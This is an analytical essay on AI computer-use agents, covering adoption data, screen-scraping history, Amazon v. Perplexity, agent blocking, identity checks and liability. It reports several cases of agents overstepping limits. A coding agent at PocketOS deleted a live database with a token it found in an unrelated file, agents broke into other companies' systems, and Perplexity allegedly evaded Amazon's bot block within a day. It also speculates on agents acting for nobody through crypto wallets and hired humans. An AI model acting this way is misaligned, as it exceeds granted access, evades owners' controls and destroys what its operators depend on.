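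This test shows that an agent with access can still be far from replacing the person. It doesn't show that access has stopped mattering, because Epoch AI supplied the accounts and workspaces. The last few percentage points of improvement could completely change who does the work, even though a rise from 65% to 82% changes little. In a small example of this, Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as agents reach the full standard on them.

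Even then, completing a task is only part of doing a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, and concludes that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that an agent could take over a profession. In these tasks, someone has already found the client, agreed on the brief and collected the files.

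### Business use before and after March 2026

If operating screens were a tipping point for the economy, business figures might shift abruptly soon after agents became good at it. GPT-5.4 passed OSWorld's human baseline in March 2026. One founder told Serafini and colleagues that models were not good enough for unaided production use until Opus 4.6 came out in February. So the period to examine is around the beginning of spring 2026.

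No sudden change is visible in how many businesses use AI or how many report an effect on profit. About a quarter of US businesses used AI by late 2026, according to US Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work was rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

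These figures would probably look much the same even if GUI skill mattered a great deal. Both surveys cover AI in general, which for many companies means a chatbot that drafts text. Both also count companies rather than the amount of work done with AI. A firm that used AI for one task in 2025 and fifty in 2026 counts once in each year, and a firm whose savings tripled still reports "an effect". If 3% of companies had made their first profit from AI because of computer-use agents, McKinsey's share would have risen from 37% to 40%, a change that could easily be missed or attributed to something else.

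Timing is also a problem, because McKinsey's respondents had at most a few months with agents that could pass the OSWorld baseline. Before an agent saves a company any money, the company has to choose a supplier, pass a security review, decide who handles failures and often rewrite its procedures, all of which costs money. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes a much longer delay. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and production around electric motors. AI may spread faster, but a flat line five months after agents passed the baseline is weak evidence either way.

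A real jump in profits would also be hard to attribute to GUI skill, because models improved at coding, planning and checking their work during the same months. Comparing similar businesses would be more informative, for example insurers' offices that work mainly through portals and those that already had APIs. If GUI skill were responsible, profits should rise more at the offices that rely on portals.

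The evidence so far consists of individual cases selected by investors. The consumer-goods data company that uses agents to repair its portal scripts told Serafini and colleagues it had halved the engineering team maintaining them and moved staff to other work. A large IT services firm has 27 workflows in which computer-use agents process roughly 1,500 to 2,100 support tickets a day. It hopes eventually to redeploy 20% to 25% of the staff on some of its contracts. Serafini and colleagues found that such agents worked best on standardised tasks with a clear procedure and an immediate way to tell whether they had succeeded. The companies they interviewed had not yet moved on to more sophisticated tasks.

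## Who decides whether an agent may use a service

An agent can finish a workflow alone only if it has access to every service involved. According to premise T3 of the argument for a threshold, GUI skill means that access no longer depends on the services' owners, because an agent can use a screen without waiting for an owner to offer an API. If so, GUI skill changes who controls access, which would be a better candidate for a change in kind than reaching more services.

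An app that depends on a service's API can become too expensive to run if the service raises the price, as happened with Reddit in 2023. The discussion site had let outside developers use its API for free for years, and a popular app called Apollo used it to display Reddit on iPhones. Reddit then announced a price of $12,000 for 50 million requests. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost roughly $1.7 million, and its developer, Christian Selig, shut it down. Anyone with a browser could still read the same discussions on Reddit's public web pages.

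An agent can use public pages like these until somebody stops it, so an owner who wants to keep agents off has to notice them, object and enforce the objection. Sceptics reply that owners can do all of this, so GUI skill only moves the dispute. Banking is the best historical test, because software operated banks' websites without the banks' consent for years before most banks offered an API.

### How finance apps got into bank accounts

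Mint, an American app launched in 2007, showed a customer's accounts at several banks on one page. Customers gave Mint their online banking passwords, and a data aggregator logged in as the customers and copied their balances by screen scraping. The banks had built nothing for this purpose, and many had not agreed to it. Aggregators such as Yodlee and, later, Plaid went on to do the same for thousands of apps.

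In Germany, the company Sofort used the method to make payments. A shopper who chose Sofort at an online checkout typed in a banking PIN and a one-time code, and Sofort logged in to the account and made the transfer. The banks' standard terms forbade customers from entering these codes on other companies' sites. In 2016 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ruled that those terms illegally restricted competition.

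American banks relied more on technical measures. In late 2015 several large ones slowed or cut off the aggregators' traffic, which left some customers with out-of-date figures in their apps. The banks had a commercial interest in doing this, but the security problem was real. An aggregator with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, and a thief who breaks into the aggregator gets many customers' passwords. An API can limit an app to reading balances. In January 2017 JPMorgan Chase agreed to supply data through an API to Intuit, which by then owned Mint.

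The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, gives licensed companies a legal right to read a customer's bank account or start a payment from it if the customer consents. The company needs no contract with the bank, and the bank can't charge for this basic access. Under technical standards that took effect in September 2019, banks could either build an API or let these companies use the ordinary online banking pages, provided that the companies identified themselves.

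A bank that chose to give financial technology companies an API generally also had to let them use its web pages in case the API failed, unless its regulator granted an exemption. The European Banking Authority had opposed this fallback, but the European Commission insisted on it after the companies complained that banks might deliberately build bad APIs. So for a time EU law treated screen access as a safeguard against the banks that controlled the APIs.

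The United States acted later and then partly reversed course. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their own financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) didn't issue a full rule to implement it until October 2024. The rule required banks to provide a free API and didn't let them rely on screen scraping instead. Banking groups sued at once. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB asked the court to strike down the rule. That summer it began a rewrite, asking among other things whether banks should be allowed to charge for access. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the rule until it finished the rewrite.

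In July 2025, without waiting for the outcome, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would charge them for data. Plaid agreed to pay in September, and by mid-November the bank had contracts with the companies that made more than 95% of the requests it received, at lower prices than it had first proposed. At the end of 2025, private contracts determined what American aggregators paid, while EU law still guaranteed free basic access.

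### What a screen is worth in a negotiation

An app that can use a bank's web pages doesn't have to accept whatever price the bank sets for its API. Let *v* be the value to the app of a year's access to one customer's account, *g* the cost of getting that access through the screen, and *a* the app's own cost of using the API. The most the app will pay the bank for the API is then

maximum fee = min(*v*, *g*) − *a*

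Suppose access is worth $10 to the app, scraping costs it $2, and using the API costs it 50 cents before any fee to the bank. The app will then pay the bank up to $1.50 for API access. If the bank's countermeasures raise the cost of scraping to $6, that limit rises to $5.50, and if they make scraping impossible, it rises to $9.50. Both sides therefore care how hard the pages are to scrape.

The history broadly fits this account. Aggregators won millions of users before they had any legal right to the data, and banks signed API agreements with companies that were already scraping their sites. Fees became common only after the aggregators had moved much of their traffic at the largest banks to APIs. But by then the government had also stopped defending its ban on fees, and either change would have weakened the aggregators' position. In Europe, legislation gave newcomers free access. Screen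 access helped them become important enough for legislators to protect, but it did not by itself make the banks' consent unnecessary.

Banking is also an unusually favourable case for newcomers. Customers have a strong claim to information about their own money, and competition authorities already watched the banks closely. A shopper who wants to send an agent to a website instead of visiting it has a weaker claim on the website's owner.

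Mint and Sofort did this without AI. That fact about them matters most for the question of a threshold, because it shows that using a service against its owner's wishes isn't a new kind of action for software. However, the scrapers needed a script for each bank, which only an aggregator with millions of users and a few hundred important banks to cover could afford. A computer-use agent reduces *g* at almost any website, including those for which no company would have paid for a script. It gives ordinary users and small companies a bargaining position that used to require a specialised business.

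### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have fought in court since November 2025 over who decides whether an agent may use a service. The facts here come mainly from *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store.

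Amazon had refused permission before Comet was released. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) also described an earlier service in which Perplexity managed Amazon accounts itself, which risked making it hard for customers to return products. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop the service and not to deploy agents in the store without Amazon's agreement, but later went back on this.

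Much of the argument was about disclosure. A browser normally sends each website a short text, the user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Comet's string didn't show when the Assistant was active. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still admitted human visitors. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it set up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's block.

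Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon likens Perplexity to a burglar who uses code instead of a lockpick. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

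On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in her view, the user's permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the access. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

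On August 4 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It did not decide whether a user's consent can outweigh an owner's refusal, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers. Smith reasons that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. Smith takes access to mean entering a computer system. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity receives screenshots from the user's computer and returns instructions. Smith concludes that the user enters Amazon's system, using the Assistant as a tool.

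The digital rights group EFF, which had argued for this reading in a brief to the court, calls it legally and technically correct. The reading is a reasonable description of a browser, but it makes the result depend on which computer sends the request. Shoppers would hardly notice that difference, and Amazon objects to the agent either way.

The court was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and judges resolve real ambiguities in such laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the law, the users who asked the Assistant to shop might have been accomplices to a crime. The court doubted that Congress had intended this.

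The court was also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court wasn't convinced that shoppers who had chosen to use an agent would blame the store for this. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene again, but on September 10 the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from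 Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling applies only to the facts then before the court, so different evidence about those servers could change the result.

### A user's consent against an owner's refusal

Three older cases help to show how much the ruling left undecided:

| Case | Who allowed it and who objected | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook v. Power Ventures (Ninth Circuit, 2016) | Users let Power into their accounts, and Facebook told Power to stop | Power broke the law by continuing |
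| Van Buren v. United States (Supreme Court, 2021) | A police officer had a valid login, but his department's rules forbade the search he ran | No violation |
| hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (Ninth Circuit, 2022) | The pages were public, and LinkedIn told hiQ to stop | Probably no violation |
| Amazon v. Perplexity (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Users asked the Assistant to shop, and Amazon objected | Perplexity probably didn't "access" Amazon's computers |

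The Power Ventures case is the closest to Amazon's situation. Power's website combined a person's contacts from several social networks on one page, and in a promotion it sent messages through Facebook to its users' friends. The court accepted that Power might at first have thought its users' consent was sufficient, but not after it received Facebook's letter. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box, because the friend's consent doesn't oblige the bank to let that person into the vault.

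That reasoning still stands. Smith distinguishes the earlier case partly because the court there assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling but notes that it isn't the outright reversal of Power Ventures that some people wanted.

In Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, not by using permitted parts for a bad purpose. This makes it hard to treat every breach of a website's terms as hacking. But the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits, or only a technical barrier can.

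hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, which anyone could view without logging in. The Ninth Circuit thought that the CFAA's idea of access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to such pages, because nobody needs authorisation to see them. LinkedIn won in the end by another route. In November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it. Amazon's turn to contract law follows the same path.

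US law therefore has no general rule that a user's consent defeats an owner's refusal. In the Ninth Circuit, using public pages despite the owner's objection probably doesn't violate the CFAA. If an agent runs on the user's computer, as Comet does, its maker probably doesn't violate the CFAA when the agent uses pages behind a login either. If the maker's own computers log in after the owner has told the maker to stop, *Power Ventures* still favours the owner. Other federal appeals courts may disagree, since the Ninth Circuit was the first to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

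Many agents are on the less protected side of this line. Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's "dots" also have cloud computers with full web browsers. When such an agent opens a shop's website, the request comes from the AI company's machines, so the argument that worked for Perplexity may not work for Meta or OpenAI. An agent usually needs a cloud computer to keep working while its owner's laptop is closed.

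Users have a legal problem too. In a footnote, Smith says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In a comment below McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. Courts may look closely at what an agent's maker does behind the scenes and hold the maker responsible beyond some point, but nobody yet knows where that point is.

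### How owners keep agents out

Amazon can refuse an agent without winning in court. Six weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Amazon argues that agents should respect a business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

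Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords, because it uses them from secure storage. The two claims about login details could both be true, since Meta's systems can hold a password that the model never reads.

Owners can refuse agents in several ways. They can ban automated use in their terms and close the accounts of customers who break the ban, without going to court. They can also list unwanted bots in a public file called `robots.txt`. In November 2025 Amazon added two of OpenAI's crawlers to its file, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information for a user's question, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file is not legally binding and that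 a bot can ignore it. Owners can also try to detect bots from signs such as how a visitor's browser identifies itself, where its requests come from or how the visitor behaves on the page, and then block the visitor or demand proof that a person is present.

Services have more trouble detecting agents that use a graphical interface than agents that call an API. An API can refuse any caller without a valid key, but a web page has to stay usable for people, so every stricter check also turns away some customers. Blocks may also be short-lived. Amazon alleges that the one on Comet lasted less than a day. But an agent has to keep evading detection, and if agents identify themselves, as Amazon demands, a service can refuse them with little more than a rule that blocks the name.

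Advertising gives many service owners a reason to refuse agents. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, much of it from sponsored products in search results. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle may ignore them. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon says that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products that don't fit their shopping history.

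Amazon has little advertising income at stake today. If agents made 0.2% of purchases on Amazon, the worldwide share in Mastercard's figures, and advertisers paid nothing for those purchases, Amazon would lose about $136 million of its $68 billion in annual advertising income. At a share of 10%, it would lose $6.8 billion. These estimates assume that advertising income is proportional to sales, and they ignore any extra sales that agents bring in. Still, they suggest that Amazon is fighting over who will control shopping in several years, and that its resistance will grow if agents become popular.

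Other owners welcome agents. In an a16z podcast reproduced in Chinese in Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), James Sun, who works on OpenAI's computer-use products for companies, says permission is rarely a problem inside a company, because the company has approved the software and wants its staff to automate their work. On the open web, he says, publishers and others who depend on advertising ask where their income will come from if agents do the reading, since in most places a page shown to an agent doesn't count as a paid view. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the subject, but Sun's account fits what Amazon has done.

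Most owners of services in the long tail have probably never considered whether agents may use them. A school district that posts its tenders as scanned PDFs earns nothing from advertising and loses nothing if an agent reads them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Agents can therefore reach public forms, whether they fill them in on screen or submit the data with a script.

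Refusing agents therefore works best at large services with money at stake, and many of those have APIs or could easily build them. T3 is most convincing at small services whose owners have built nothing for agents but don't object to them. GUI skill removes the dependence on owners there, because nobody has to persuade thousands of school districts to build something for agents, whereas at Amazon it only changes who has to act first.

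This advantage may not last, because owners can leave the blocking to another company. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The measure targets programs that collect text for AI models, not agents that run errands for a user. If Cloudflare or its competitors also blocked agents by default, a small organisation could end up refusing them without having decided to.

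### Structured actions inside the page

WebMCP is an attempt to get owners' consent without asking them to build a separate API. It's a proposed web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft developed, and it lets a web page offer an agent a list of actions. Simplified, a shop's page might contain this description:

```
name: "add_to_cart"
description: "Add a product to the shopping cart"
inputs: item_id, quantity
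```

When an agent opens the page in a browser that supports WebMCP, the browser gives the agent the page's list of tools. The agent can then call `add_to_cart` with a product and a quantity instead of looking for the button. The page's code carries out the action in the same session, so the user is already logged in and can watch the cart change. An ordinary MCP server runs separately from the page and needs its own way to identify the user.

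OpenAI has added support for WebMCP to the browser inside its app. Sun describes the interface as the website itself, not an API. In his example of booking a trip, the agent does the tedious searching, the person looks through the hotels because that part is enjoyable, and the agent takes over again to enter the card details. A site that earns money from visitors may prefer this to an API because a human still sees its pages, including the advertisements.

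For T3, though, the main feature of an API is that the owner decides what to offer, and WebMCP has the same feature. A hotel site could offer an action for searching rooms but none for cancelling a booking. It could also limit how often agents call an action, or remove the list of actions. If agents could use only these actions, they would depend on owners as much as Apollo depended on Reddit.

An agent that can operate a GUI has an alternative as long as the ordinary page remains open to it. If the hotel's list has no action for cancelling, the agent can look for the "cancel" link meant for people. The European fallback rule similarly required a bank with a poor API to let licensed companies use its web pages. No such rule protects an agent on a hotel's website, so the hotel can forbid it to click the link.

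## Accounts, identity checks and liability

An agent that can use every page on the web may still be unable to open a bank account. Both sides of the threshold debate assume that the interface is what holds agents back. On a rival view, agents mainly lack legal standing, the capacity to hold an account, own property, be bound by a contract and be sued. Software doesn't have the standing that people and companies have, whether it acts through an API or a GUI.

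### What a bank has to ask

The US rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), normally requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Americans give a taxpayer number, and foreigners can give a passport number instead. A company gives its place of business and its taxpayer number.

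An agent could type these details into a web form or, where a bank accepts applications from software, send them in a request like this:

```json
{ "name": "", "date_of_birth": "", "address": "", "taxpayer_id": "" }
```

The two routes lead to the same difficulty, because an agent applying for itself has nothing true to put in most of the fields.

The bank then has to verify the answers. It can ask an individual for a driver's license or passport, and a company for its articles of incorporation or business license. It can also check the details against a credit agency or a public database. The rule expressly covers customers who never appear in person, so an agent's lack of a body isn't what rules it out. The bank must be able to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. For cases where it can't, its procedures must set out when to refuse or close an account and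 when to file a suspicious activity report.

A customer is generally a person that opens a new account, according to guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. "Person" includes companies and other bodies that the law recognises. Under the regulations, if an individual opens an account for a group that isn't a legal person, such as a local club, that individual is the customer. If someone opened an account for an AI agent, the same logic would make that human the customer.

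A company set up for the agent would still usually need an identifiable person behind it. A company needs a taxpayer number, and the US tax authority requires nearly every applicant to name an individual who controls the company. If a bank can't verify a company from its papers, it may have to check the individuals with authority over the account. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then leave. Other lawyers doubt that this works, partly because many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Even if it did work, the company, not the agent, would have legal standing, and a human would have had to create it.

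Britain's Money Laundering Regulations of 2017 lead to much the same result. A bank must identify the customer and verify their identity using a reliable, independent source. For a company, it must obtain the registered number and office and take reasonable steps to verify the directors' names. It must also identify any person who claims to act for the customer and check that the customer authorised them. The bank can check the identity of an employee or a relative, but an agent working through a customer's login has no such identity to verify, so the bank has to treat it as the customer's tool or block it.

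US brokers must collect the same four items as banks. Cloud companies usually ask only for an email address, a phone number that can receive a code, a payment card and acceptance of the terms. The card provides much of the identity check, since a bank has already identified the cardholder. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities themselves.

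### Contracts that no human read

An agent doesn't need standing to make a contract for someone else. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the wording of Minnesota's version (Minnesota Legislature, *Automated Transactions*, 2000). It also lets an electronic agent form a contract with a human. Every US state except New York has adopted UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. A federal law with a similar provision covers New York.

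UETA defines an electronic agent as a program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. The definition doesn't mention the interface. Its drafters gave two examples, a bookseller's website that accepts an order and a car maker's computer that sends orders to a supplier's computer. A person who clicks "buy" on the bookseller's site is dealing with an electronic agent, but if an AI agent clicks the button, two electronic agents are dealing with each other, as they would be if the AI agent had sent the order through an API.

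The Act depends on a person being behind each program. It defines a "transaction" as taking place between two or more persons, who can be individuals, companies or other legal or commercial entities. The drafters' commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. The drafters foresaw software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such software arrived. But if an agent works for nobody, there is no party behind it for section 14 to bind.

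Using an agent can also reduce the user's legal protection. Suppose a shopper wants one kettle but orders ten from an automated checkout that offers no chance to correct the mistake. Under section 10 of UETA, the shopper can cancel if they promptly tell the shop, return the kettles and have not benefited from them. This covers only errors that an individual makes. If the shopper's agent ordered the ten kettles, whether by clicking or through an API, the shopper has to rely on the general law of mistake. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, UETA suggests that purchases by AI agents can be valid, which is why these errors matter.

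The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which is binding only in countries that enact it. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 4 lets the parties use any method. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists direct exchange between computers, orders through websites, screen-scraping bots and shopping bots as forms of automated contracting.

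So neither text makes the validity of a contract depend on the interface, though a service's own terms might. Under UNCITRAL's guide, a court may deny effect to an automated action on other grounds, such as a contract that requires a human to carry it out. Such terms are one way owners refuse agents, and they could apply to an API as easily as to a web page.

Article 7 of the Model Law sets out who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. Unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. More than one person may fit that description when one company runs the agent and someone else gives it instructions. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It also describes automated systems as tools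 with "no independent will or legal personality".

In 2017, after a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades, as it had done. Because the program always did what its code prescribed, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing it. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose output nobody wrote in advance. UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a party "knows" when a machine acts for it, then left the matter to judges. An optional UNCITRAL article would stop the other party from relying on a machine's action if the machine's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

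### Who answers for the agent

Attributing an order to someone doesn't settle who pays for the harm it causes. In the best-known case, from November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could fly at full price and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy page ruled out such claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused the refund.

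In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees.

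The decision comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline barely explained its argument and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot only gave information and didn't buy or sell anything. But later rulings support the same conclusion. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That case was also about information, but the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling did concern an agent, and it treated the Assistant as the user's tool, not as a person or a company.

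In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

Federal policy is less settled. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026), a commentator on business and AI, reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson objected in September 2026 to treating AI tools as if they were people. Brinsa stresses that the remarks aren't law. Brinsa also describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke the company's written rules and deleted its live database in about nine seconds, using an API token it had found in an unrelated file. Ferguson's point that agents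 do as they're told doesn't fit this case, but the agent never had more access than the company's systems gave it.

The law is less helpful when several people or companies may be to blame. The developer trained the model, PocketOS ran it where it could reach a powerful token, and the cloud provider let one request delete everything. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal answer after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) also calls the question wide open for harm to consumers. The dispute is over which person or company pays. None of the rulings or statutes cited here treats the agent as a possible defendant, and it has no assets to pay damages with.

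Under US law, a bank customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days loses at most $50 to unauthorised transfers. But if the customer gave someone the password, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Congress wrote this rule in 1978 with people in mind. If an AI agent has the password and pays the wrong supplier, the customer will probably bear the loss. If the agent pays a thief because of a hidden instruction on a web page, it is much less certain who bears the loss. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reported that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents, and whether they do so unfairly.

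### Identity badges for agents

Banks and card networks want to know which agent they are dealing with and whose it is. *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) quotes an executive at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, who calls this the next compliance challenge after "know your customer". US banks have already found unvetted agents in customers' accounts (Hale, 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*). Speakers at a banking conference in June said that fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

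The card networks' schemes help shops identify approved agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop with a secret key. The shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists, to confirm that the agent comes from a company Visa has vetted. The request can also carry details that help the shop recognise the customer. In Mastercard's Agent Pay, a payment token links a customer's card to a registered agent. Payment mandates add a record of what the customer allowed.

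A credential like this shows which company runs the agent and which customer's money it can spend, but it gives the agent no legal standing. It stops working for payments once the customer cancels the card. Public blockchain registers are less strict, since they can list an agent without anyone checking who is behind it, but an entry there doesn't let the agent own property or appear in court either.

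These schemes also don't settle how much a customer can delegate. Liang's *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (2026) reports that UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, has asked for clearer rules on digital verification because agents raise new questions about authorisation, delegation and liability. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (June 2026) notes that the means of verifying agents have not kept up with interest in using them. A shop that can't tell whether an agent has authority may turn it away, even though the customer has a legal right to buy.

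### Acting for someone, or for nobody

Supporters of either argument about interfaces can reasonably reply that most agents act for someone who already has standing. Claudius ran a shop for Anthropic, and Comet's Assistant shops for the person using the browser. An agent that retyped British benefit applications would use the department's logins, so whether it could do the job would depend on how well it operated the old systems' screens.

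In Kremer's O-ring formula, output is the product of several factors. Standing, where an action requires it, can be treated as one of these factors, equal to 1 if someone supplies it and 0 if nobody does. Without it, the product is 0 and the agent can't complete the action, however good its interface is. If someone supplies it, the result depends on the other factors, such as permission, judgement and the interface.

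| What the agent needs | Agent acting for a customer | Agent acting for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| A bank or brokerage account | Uses the customer's | Can't open one honestly |
| A binding contract | Binds the customer | Has no legal party on its side |
| A server | Charges the customer's cloud account | Needs a provider that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't check identity |
| A supplier's web portal | Uses the customer's login, so GUI skill may be the limit | Can sign up only where nobody checks identity |
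| Someone to answer for a loss | Usually the customer or a company involved | Whoever released it, if anyone can find them |

The rival view is therefore a weak objection to GUI skill in ordinary business, where a customer or employer supplies the standing. It is a much stronger objection to the idea that GUI skill would let agents take part in the economy on their own account, but it is slightly overstated even there. A program can control a cryptocurrency wallet without being a legal person, and x402 sellers deliver to anyone whose payment is valid. GUI skill would widen such an agent's choices, because many websites ask new users for little more than an email address. But the agent would have no legal right to the money it controlled. It couldn't sue a seller who kept the payment and delivered nothing, and it would usually have to pass an identity check to turn its digital dollars into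 a bank balance.

An agent could try paying a person to open a bank account for it. RentAHuman already has listings for work that involves using accounts on other services. But the worker would be the bank's customer and could withdraw the whole balance, and the agent would have no legal claim to get it back.
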